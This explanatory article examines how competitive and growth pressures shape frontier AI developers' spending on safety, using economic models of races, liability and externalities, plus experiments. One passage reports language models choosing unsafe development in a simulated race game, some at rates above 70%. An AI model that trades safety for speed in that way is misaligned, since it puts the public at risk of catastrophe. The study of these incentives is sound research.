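# How competition and the pursuit of growth affect what technology firms spend on safety

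## What is safety investment, and why might a firm make too little of it?

Safety investment is what a technology company spends to keep its products from doing harm. The money comes from the same budget the company uses to keep up with rivals, satisfy investors and grow. Economists have studied how firms make this choice for decades, often using cars or power plants as examples. The main case today is artificial intelligence, especially frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. OpenAI said in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to under-invest in safety.

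### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is anything a firm gives up to reduce harm from its products, whether money, staff, computing power, time or a release it holds back. Testing before release is the most familiar form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to tighten security, restrict use and monitor in real time if a model could meaningfully help a novice make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Firms also pay for safety research, such as work on "machine unlearning", which tries to train dangerous knowledge out of a model, though current methods are fragile and can damage the model's other abilities. Security spending protects the model from theft and tampering. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, lists encryption and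 access controls that involve several people among its measures for riskier systems.

Investing in safety can mean taking more time before a release or not releasing a system at all. Naver, a South Korean internet company, may keep a risky system from the public until it has added safety measures. Meta's framework rules out releasing a model that Meta rates as high risk, and Meta would stop developing one that it rates as critical. These are written commitments, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders do little to check whether developers keep them.

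Monitoring continues after release and can interrupt customers' work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. Anthropic, competing for the same customers, advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions.

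OpenAI's warning describes a safety-performance tradeoff, meaning how much speed or capability a firm must give up for a given gain in safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat this tradeoff as large, small or even negative, depending on the case. It is large when each gain in performance makes the system harder to keep safe. It disappears when only safe systems perform well in the market, as with self-driving cars, which few people will buy if they crash. Some AI safety work also helps a product sell. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of chatbots that present invented claims as fact. A firm that fixed this problem would win customers, so firms work hard on it without any prompting. Firms may spend too little on work that makes a product safer without making it sell better.

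### Four reasons to spend too little

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses a simple standard for how much a firm should spend on safety. Let *x* be the cost of the care a firm takes, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* the harm an accident does. Society does best when the firm chooses the *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)L*, which is the point where one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar. A firm interested only in profit counts only the part of *L* that it will have to bear, so if that part is smaller than *L*, the firm spends too little.

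Real firms care about more than profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call the assumption that firms care only about profit implausible, and use it as a kind of worst case because people's other motives mostly favour caution. The law can also require a firm to consider other interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, describes a requirement to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. The board decides how much weight to give each.

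A hypothetical firm that cares only about profit is about to release a product with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident. The accident would cost the firm $1 billion and other people $9 billion. A few more months of testing would cut the chance to 1% and cost the firm $40 million. That reduction is worth $10 million to the firm (1% of $1 billion) and $100 million to society as a whole, including the firm (1% of $10 billion). After subtracting the cost of testing, society would gain $60 million from the delay but the firm would lose $30 million, so it releases the product now.

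The $9 billion is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Askell and her co-authors cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. With AI, the victims may have no dealings with the developer at all, as when someone uses a model to make sexual images of another person without their consent. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus has little on the risks to everyone else. Companies write prospectuses for investors, so the imbalance doesn't reveal Anthropic's motives. But it does illustrate that harm to outsiders enters a firm's books only when it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost sale.

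Customers are in a better position than outsiders because they can refuse to pay. Suppose that $4 billion of the $9 billion would fall on the firm's own customers. The delay is then worth $40 million to them, and they would pay up to that much more for the tested product if they could tell that it was safer. Counting its own $10 million, the firm would gain $50 million from a delay that costs $40 million, so it would wait. Business buyers of AI models have reason to pay for safety, as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) argues, because accidents cost them money. But they have to be able to tell a safe model from a risky one, and Askell and colleagues doubt that most can: a passenger cannot judge aviation software, and neural networks are hard to interpret even for the people who build them. Buyers could wait to see which products fail, which is tolerable if the failures are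 small but useless for a catastrophe. The developer may also misjudge the risk, and an overconfident one will spend too little even on preventing harm that it would have to pay for in full.

Making the firm pay for all the harm would persuade it to delay only if it had enough assets. If a court would charge it the whole $9 billion and it could pay, the delay would be worth $100 million to the firm, and it would wait. But a firm can't lose more than it owns. If this one owns $3 billion, an accident costs it at most $3 billion, so the delay is worth $30 million and the firm skips it. It would need assets of more than $4 billion for the delay to be worth its cost.

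Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem. In his model, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability as if it created $30,000. His other example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant that should not be built at all. The problem can arise without any competitor. Trout, drawing on the economist T. Randolph Beard, describes one effect in the opposite direction. Money spent on precautions is money that victims could have claimed after a bankruptcy, so precautions effectively cost a poor firm slightly less. For rare disasters, this effect is too small to matter.

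How much this limit matters for AI developers depends on the size of the disaster. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, estimated from 2025 finances that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion judgment and that most start-ups probably could not, while OpenAI's case was unclear. Trout concluded that the limit was not the industry's main distortion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it could now pay such a judgment several times over. But every developer is judgment-proof for accidents of the size Anthropic itself warns about. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning to investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

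A delay also gives rivals time to take customers. Suppose the firm with the 2% risk loses customers worth $50 million in profit to a faster competitor while it tests. Waiting now costs the firm $90 million for the same $10 million benefit, so its net loss grows from $30 million to $80 million. Society's gain is still $60 million, because the rival earns what the firm gives up. The gap between the firm's outcome and society's therefore widens from $90 million to $140 million. The remedies also become less effective. Customers who can see the difference would raise the benefit to $50 million, which no longer covers the cost, and a firm with full liability would wait only if it had more than $9 billion in assets.

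The $100 million benefit to society assumes that the rival's product is no riskier than the tested one. If it is as dangerous as the untested one, customers who switch to it still face that risk, and a delay by one firm alone produces less than $100 million in safety benefits. Developers use a version of this argument. Anthropic supports pacing, which means deliberately limiting the growth of AI capability to a rate that safety work can match, but according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it will not slow down alone.

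A firm sometimes loses less by being late. Askell and colleagues write that an early firm can gain secrets or patents, customers who find it hard to switch, and first claim on scarce chips and researchers. But a later firm can also gain, for example by copying the leader's research and learning from its mistakes, and they concede that in many markets the later firm does better. Their argument holds only where being early brings at least a moderate advantage.

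### Competitive pressure and growth pressure

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems, has said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure is one reason companies keep developing a technology they think could cause human extinction (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Commercial pressure includes two forces that don't always occur together.

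The political scientist Allan Dafoe describes competitive pressure as how much a firm's chance of winning rises with a little more effort to win, with rivals' effort held fixed. Pressure is zero if the winner is drawn by lot, because effort changes nothing. It is close to zero for a firm far ahead or far behind, and high when rivals are closely matched. The contest formula in Jensen and colleagues, where a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance, can illustrate this. If one of two equally good firms improves its performance by 10%, its chance rises from 50% to about 52.4%. For a firm nine times as good as its rival, the same improvement raises the chance only from 90% to about 90.8%. Pressure in this sense depends on how close the rivals are, so an industry with many firms can exert less of it than an industry with two.

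Growth pressure is the push to expand revenue, users or capability. It comes from investors, debts, spending commitments or targets, and a firm can face it even without a close rival. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power came to roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's count, and it must find that money regardless of how its competitors do.

A monopolist can face just as much of this pressure. Suppose the invented firm has no rival but owes its lenders a $50 million penalty if it misses a revenue target, and that the delay would make it miss the target. Waiting again costs $90 million and leaves the firm $80 million worse off, the same as when a competitor was taking its customers, even though its competitive pressure is now zero. Removing the rival would not have helped, and it might have done some harm. Askell and colleagues note that a firm sure of remaining the only seller probably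 has a weaker market incentive to be safe, though it still has some.

### The prisoner's dilemma and what it leaves out

When people say that firms are in a race to the bottom on safety, they usually mean a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The delay example is not yet one, because even if both firms agreed to wait and no customers moved, each would spend $40 million to gain $10 million. Both would rather rush, at the expense of outsiders, so an agreement between the firms alone would not produce the delay.

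The dilemma appears if testing is cheap. In this example, the delay costs $5 million instead of $40 million, each firm that waits still gets a $10 million benefit, and a firm that releases first takes $50 million in profit from one that waits. The table shows each firm's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with both releasing now.

| | Firm B waits | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | A: +5, B: +5 | A: −45, B: +50 |
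| **Firm A releases now** | A: +50, B: −45 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B waits, A earns 50 by releasing and 5 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 0 by releasing and loses 45 by waiting. Releasing is better by 45 in either case, so A would release even if it fully trusted B to wait. The same holds for B, so both release and earn nothing, though each would have earned 5 if both had waited. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

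The table describes a single round, but firms release products repeatedly. A firm that rushes today gains $45 million over waiting. If its rival then stops waiting too, the firm loses $5 million in every later round. Ignoring interest, nine such rounds cancel the gain. Patient firms that foresee no last round can therefore keep each other careful, which is why Askell and colleagues think one-round games make the prospects look worse than they are. They make an exception for AI if progress is so fast that one system decides the contest, because there would then be no later rounds in which to respond to a firm that rushed.

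The table also leaves out shared disasters, which hurt both firms whoever causes them. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, nobody collects the prize after a disaster and every player takes a loss. If an accident at either firm would cost each of them $1 billion, waiting together is worth $15 million to each instead of $5 million, yet each still does better by rushing. If the cost to each firm is above $5.5 billion, avoiding a single percentage point of risk is worth more than the $55 million at stake in testing costs and customers, so each firm waits whatever the other does. A firm with less than $5.5 billion in assets cannot lose that much, so it still rushes. Researchers use formal race models to study how such choices change with the size of a firm's lead and with what it knows about its rivals.

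Another assumption behind the table is that each firm sees what the other has done. Release dates are public, but a rival cannot easily tell whether a firm ran its tests properly or cut them short, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised external audits of developers' safety frameworks. Caution also comes in degrees, and a firm may neglect safety without deciding to. When firms see only part of what their rivals do, the threat of punishment that sustains cooperation in repeated play is weaker, because a firm cannot respond to a breach it has not noticed and may punish a rival that kept its word.

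## What do models of races predict about speed and safety?

Real developers can choose any degree of caution between waiting and releasing now, the only two options in the prisoner's dilemma. Economists study that choice with models of races, which are contests that reward finishing before rivals. Each firm decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the modeller works out which choices form an equilibrium. The results depend so heavily on the assumptions that two of the models below give different answers about whether a third competitor makes a race more dangerous.

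### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability *1 − s* and otherwise works as intended.

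Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets *1 − e*, where *e* is its enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's success as 40% as bad as a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

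Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.4, both know this, and enmity is 1. If B drops all its precautions, its score is 0.4. A can match that score with a safety level of 0.3, but if it were any more careful, B could overtake it. So A builds its AI with a 70% chance of disaster, even though it was well ahead in capability.

With an enmity of 0.5, A can keep its safety level as high as 0.6. Its score is then 0.1, which B could beat by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. But B would then have about a 30% chance of a success worth 1, for an expected value of about 0.3. B can already expect 0.3 if it lets A win, because A succeeds 60% of the time and B values A's success at 0.5. B therefore has no reason to cut. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This fits Dafoe's idea that competitive pressure is high when rivals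 are closely matched.

If both teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third, so at an enmity of 1 the average chance of disaster is 67%. The chance is lower when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose both keep the same safety level *s*, and one considers cutting it by a small amount, *ε*. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*, and winning is worth *s* more than losing, so the average gain is *εs*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely by *ε*, for an average loss of *ε/2*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

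Knowledge raises the risk because closely matched teams learn that a small cut in safety will decide the race. A leader that knows its lead is 0.05 keeps a safety level of only 0.05. A team that knows nothing has less reason to make the same cut, because it would beat or lose to most of its possible rivals regardless. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

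Their formulas give the following chances of disaster. A higher *µ* means that capability matters more in the race compared with what a team can gain by skipping precautions.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5, *µ* = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Three teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 1** | 67% | 75% | 75% |
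| **Two teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. But firms today know something about their own progress, so the other two columns are more relevant to them, and which of those is safer varies. At an enmity of 0.5, the race is safer when teams can see each other's progress. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu likewise finds that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage nearly settles who wins. So the model does not support a general rule that firms should hide their progress from each other.

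### More firms, and racing at a loss

Adding a third team raised the risk in the table. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but slows it down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so the danger rises even though the industry has no more to spend.

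The calculation for two ignorant teams suggests why adding rivals can encourage cuts in safety. A cut hurts a team only when it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. With three teams instead of two, the expected loss from a cut falls from *ε/2* to *ε/3*, while in that model the gain stays the same.

Polborn (2025) had found the opposite a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. The loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the risk of a catastrophe, which destroys everyone's payoff. Looser restrictions also make a player's technology stronger and so more likely to win. With *N* evenly matched players, the gain in winning chances from a slight loosening is proportional to *(N − 1)/N²*, which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. But the first player to loosen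 raises the risk by the same amount however many others there are. So if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, a single developer is safest, two competitors are the most dangerous, and each additional competitor makes the race a little safer.

The two results differ because danger arises differently in each model. In the 2025 model, a player who shows restraint loses only strength, and only the most reckless player's choice affects the risk. In the 2026 model, safety takes resources that a firm could have used to arrive sooner. Whether a merger between two AI firms would make the race safer depends on which model is closer to the truth and on how many firms would remain.

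Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of firms, firms spend so little on safety that reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet they race anyway. With fewer firms, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the same critical number the race is on. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms.

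A firm can have good reason to join a race even when it expects a loss, if a rival will race anyway. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the firm that achieves it, every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and firms in a crowded race build AI with a 60% chance of disaster. The winner expects 40 from success and −60 from disaster, a total of −20, so a firm with no rivals would rather build nothing. But if a rival is going to build the same AI anyway, a firm that stays out faces the same 60% risk with no chance of the prize. It expects −60, so it does better by racing. Dziuda uses this reasoning to explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on it.

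A worse disaster does not change the advantage of winning. If each firm loses 1,000 instead of 100 in a disaster, the winner expects −560 and the firm that stays out expects −600, so winning is still better by 40. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models this effect. The loss from a shared catastrophe is part of the payoff for both deploying first and waiting, so it cancels when a firm compares them. Tan calls the conditions under which firms deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because firms expect a loss under more conditions but have the same incentive to go first.

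The cancellation requires that the rival will deploy regardless of what the firm does. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. A large enough shared loss from an accident had the same effect in the earlier two-firm example, because each firm's own delay reduced the risk. A firm that takes Tan's model as a guide therefore assumes that its own caution cannot reduce the danger much. That may be right for one of several evenly matched competitors, but the model does not test this assumption about the technology and the rivals.

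### How much safety must a month of delay buy?

In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a cautious lab removes only its own part of the shared risk. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for research that makes AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. The more computing power a lab uses for capability research, the sooner it reaches the end of the period.

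Gan measures danger with a hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates. Delay lowers this sum because safety knowledge accumulates. In Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay also adds some danger because labs keep risky systems in use for longer. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay.

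Suppose *N* labs are level and one of them considers finishing a month sooner. This would raise the industry's cumulative hazard by *V/N*, because the lab's systems account for only one *N*th of the danger. In return, the lab would get its money a month earlier, which is worth *r*, the monthly discount rate.

It also becomes more likely to win the prize of commercial leadership. Gan describes how much a lead matters with a number, *κ*. A month's lead raises a level lab's chance of winning by about *κ(N − 1)/N²*. Let *π* be the prize's share of everything the labs together stand to gain. The prize is then *Nπ* times as large as what one lab expects to receive, so the better odds are worth *κ(N − 1)π/N* to it, as a fraction of its expected payoff. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the two gains:

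*V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives:

*V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle, which is how much safety a month of delay must add before a racing lab will accept the delay. Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5. For three labs, *Nr* is 0.75% and *κ(N − 1)π* is 7.5%, so the hurdle is about 8.3% a month.

Under a common rule, all labs slow down or speed up together. Finishing a month sooner puts the whole of *V* at greater risk, and no lab gains on another, so the only benefit is *r*. The hurdle falls to 0.25% a month, about one thirty-third of the racing hurdle. Three racing labs would reject a month's delay that cut the cumulative hazard by five percentage points, although they would gain by delaying together.

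The table gives the outcomes in Gan's main scenario.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Three labs, prize unaffected by speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Three labs under a common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Two labs racing** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
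| **Four labs racing** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75% figure and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, and chose *κ* to produce that share. The first row therefore repeats the assumptions, and only the other rows are results. With this *κ*, a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, which is a fairly mild advantage for a race this fast.

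In Gan's calculations, the share of the danger that comes from competition for the prize depends on which of two causes is removed first. If speed no longer affects who wins, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, a drop of 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69 points that a common rule would remove. If each lab instead first has to count all the hazard that its own research adds, the risk falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, which accounts for only 39% of the 69 points. Both calculations are correct. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates needs only a third as much reason to speed up, so the two causes strengthen each other and there is no single right way to divide the blame. Competition's share averages 65% across the two orders.

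These shares also depend on the 75% starting chance of catastrophe. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a common rule lowers the chance to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order. The average is 44%, so competition for the prize is no longer the larger cause. The model does not work if the starting risk is below about 12% or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* then makes labs choose the assumed speed. In the cases where it does work, racing labs go faster than they would if they chose their speed together.

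The hurdle rises from 5.0% with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, partly because Gan assumes that the labs divide a fixed total hazard, so each lab takes a smaller share of it into account as their number grows. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, each may do less capability research as the number grows. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because more labs are creating it.

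In Gan's model, labs would slow down without a rule on speed if they all immediately published all their capability findings. No lab could get ahead, so none would have a reason to race. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so the lab would have to account for the full hazard it added. The hurdle would fall to *r*, as it does under a common rule. This conflicts with the usual worry that publishing dangerous research speeds everyone up. But a lab that published late or kept some work private would regain a reason to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings too.

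Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule covered all three. Making safety research more productive also helps less than expected, because labs respond by speeding up. If safety research were 25% more productive, the risk at the original speed would be 63%, but labs raise capability research to 61% and the risk ends up at 66%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, and concludes that the accord would not slow the race.

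### Race games with people and language models

Models predict what rational firms would do if the models' assumptions held, and experiments can at least show whether people under similar incentives behave that way. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Their game grew out of earlier theoretical work such as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020). In that paper's model, firms copy whichever strategy earns more. If unsafe firms move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, unsafe development spreads when its risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, even though the firms would do better if all were safe. Above that range, safe development spreads without intervention.

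In the experiment, both players chose safe or unsafe development in each round and saw the other's choice only afterwards. A safe choice moved the player's company forward one step and earned 1 point, or 0.6 if the rival chose unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and earned 2.4 points against a safe rival or 2 against an unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end received 100 points, and tied companies split them.

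Only a company that won or tied risked losing everything. The probability of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of ending with nothing. Different pairs played with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, and 340 people completed the experiment.

The main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance, failed. People played about as unsafely with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to gamble did not predict how they played. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which differed modestly from the other two. The regressions and the discussion point to more unsafe play in this group, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

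The paper's positive findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. In the clearest of these findings, a player's odds of being unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model, if the other company had been unsafe in the previous round. This resembles the conditional cooperation that can keep firms careful in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it also spreads carelessness.

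The experiment supports the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, less strongly than it supports the claim that people respond to a rival's recklessness. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, but only when both companies had been safe in the previous round. Even then, the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two full models. When the player had just been unsafe, the estimated difference was reversed.

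The experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival, with no comparison group. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this, and also that a reckless winner lost only its own points and hurt nobody else. The game therefore leaves out the externality on which the formal models' results largely depend.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, human players had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models all chose it more than 70% of the time, with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite the highest at 83%. People varied widely in how they played, while most of the models each played in a small number of ways. GPT-5.4-nano came closest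 to the human average, but over half of its games fitted none of the common patterns the researchers found.

They also ran races with three, four and five players, but the results cannot show whether adding firms in itself makes a race more dangerous, because the points a company could earn and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither model's rate rose steadily with more players.

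The wording of the instructions mattered far more than the number of rivals. In five of the seven models, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is unclear how well the seven models could follow the game, because Pham and colleagues checked this only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among them. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The results may help a firm that lets AI agents make development decisions judge how much the agents' instructions matter, but they are poor evidence of what human managers would do.

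### What the predictions depend on

The first assumption is that the winner takes a prize which the others lose. Armstrong and colleagues represent this with a parameter called enmity. When two teams know each other's capabilities, halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. In Gan's model, the chance falls from 75% to 49% if either a lead is made half as decisive or the prize is cut from half of what the labs stand to gain to a quarter. Askell and her co-authors note that being first is not always an advantage, and neither race model measures how much it is worth to AI developers. Gan chose a value that would produce the assumed speed.

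Both models also build in an assumption about how firms can trade safety for speed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. But Jensen and colleagues allow for products that sell only if they are safe, and a race to develop such products rewards caution. Gan's conclusions depend just as much on whether time makes AI safer. If safety knowledge did not accumulate, a month of delay would only mean another month with dangerous systems in use, and even labs under a common rule would have no safety reason to slow down. People who disagree about slowing AI development often disagree about whether time makes AI safer, and a race model can't settle that question because the answer is one of its assumptions.

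In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of research and keeps to it, so none can reward a rival for slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can respond to each other over time, so both may pause for a while in equilibrium.

Most of these models also assume that a disaster ruins every competitor. This gives firms a strong selfish reason for caution, which they would not have if the harm fell mainly on other people. Gan's common rule does what is best for the labs as a group, ignoring the people a catastrophe would hurt and the customers who would have to wait for better AI. Counting the potential victims would favour a takeoff period even longer than 69 months, while counting the customers would favour a shorter one.

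## When does competition make products safer?

Caution can help a firm compete if customers prefer more careful firms, although in most race models a firm that takes more care only falls behind. Someone who has had an accident with one company's product can buy from a rival, which is impossible under a monopoly. Business buyers can refuse to sign a contract until the seller supplies test results or agrees to cover certain losses. A firm with a good record can advertise it and charge more.

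As with the firm deciding whether to delay its product, competition for customers improves safety only if the harm falls on buyers and they can tell which product is safer. Rival products also have to differ in safety, because a customer who switches to an equally dangerous product takes business from the first seller but is no safer.

### One AI provider and its competing clients

Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at the INSAIT institute in Sofia, models a market with these features in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays a fine or its reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly.

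Both sides can pay for more safety training. The provider moves first, and its training improves the model for every agency. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency can add training of its own, which helps only that agency, before deciding how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is

*c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β*

Here *n* is the provider's safety data, counting the model's existing training as one unit, and *k* is the agency's own data. *a* is the cost that remains no matter how much training anyone does, and *b* measures how expensive accidents are. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's data carries over to the agency's work. *β* describes how quickly accidents decline with more data, though each additional unit helps less than the one before.

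Safer chatbots lower an agency's costs, which lets it take sales from its rivals. Suppose three agencies offer services that are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). In Tsoy's equations, an improvement that raises one agency's profit by $2.5 million takes $0.5 million from each of the other two, so the three together gain only $1.5 million. If the improvement costs $2 million, each agency will buy it. Once all three have bought it, each has gained $2.5 million, lost $1 million to its rivals' improvements and spent $2 million, which leaves it $0.5 million worse off than if none of them had.

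This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between two firms deciding whether to rush a release, except that here the outcome the firms regret is the safer one. So competing clients invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's joint profit. If *β* is 1, the three agencies in this example choose a safety level about 29% above the one that would maximize joint profit.

The level of investment that maximizes agencies' joint profit can still be too low for society, because joint profit doesn't count what customers gain when agencies' costs fall. With services this similar, competing agencies invest more than is best for firms and customers combined only if there are more than seven agencies. This comparison leaves out accidents that hurt customers but cost the agency nothing.

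Adding more agencies does not necessarily make the chatbots safer either. Each agency sells less when it has more rivals, so it has less to gain from lowering its cost per sale. In the same example, going from two agencies to three reduces the safety level the agencies choose by about 7%. The provider, however, has more reason to work on safety, because it can charge more clients for the same work. With enough clients, the provider may do so much safety work that the agencies stop doing any themselves.

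The provider may still do too little. Suppose it could spend $2 million on safety training that would save each of the three agencies $1 million of training of its own, for a net industry gain of $1 million. If the provider has half the bargaining power, it can recover at most $1.5 million through higher fees, so it does not do the training. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid it to, but each negotiates only its own fee, after the provider has already chosen how much to invest. Tsoy says only that the provider *may* underinvest, because it can also spend more than would maximize joint profit when agencies do no training of their own. In that case, each agency will pay for safety that helps it take sales from the others.

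In an extension of this model with several providers, an agency that can threaten to switch pays a lower fee. The threat does not change how much a provider earns from making its AI model slightly safer, so safety investment stays the same. The model supports the claim that competition among businesses that use AI encourages safety, but not the claim that competition among frontier developers does.

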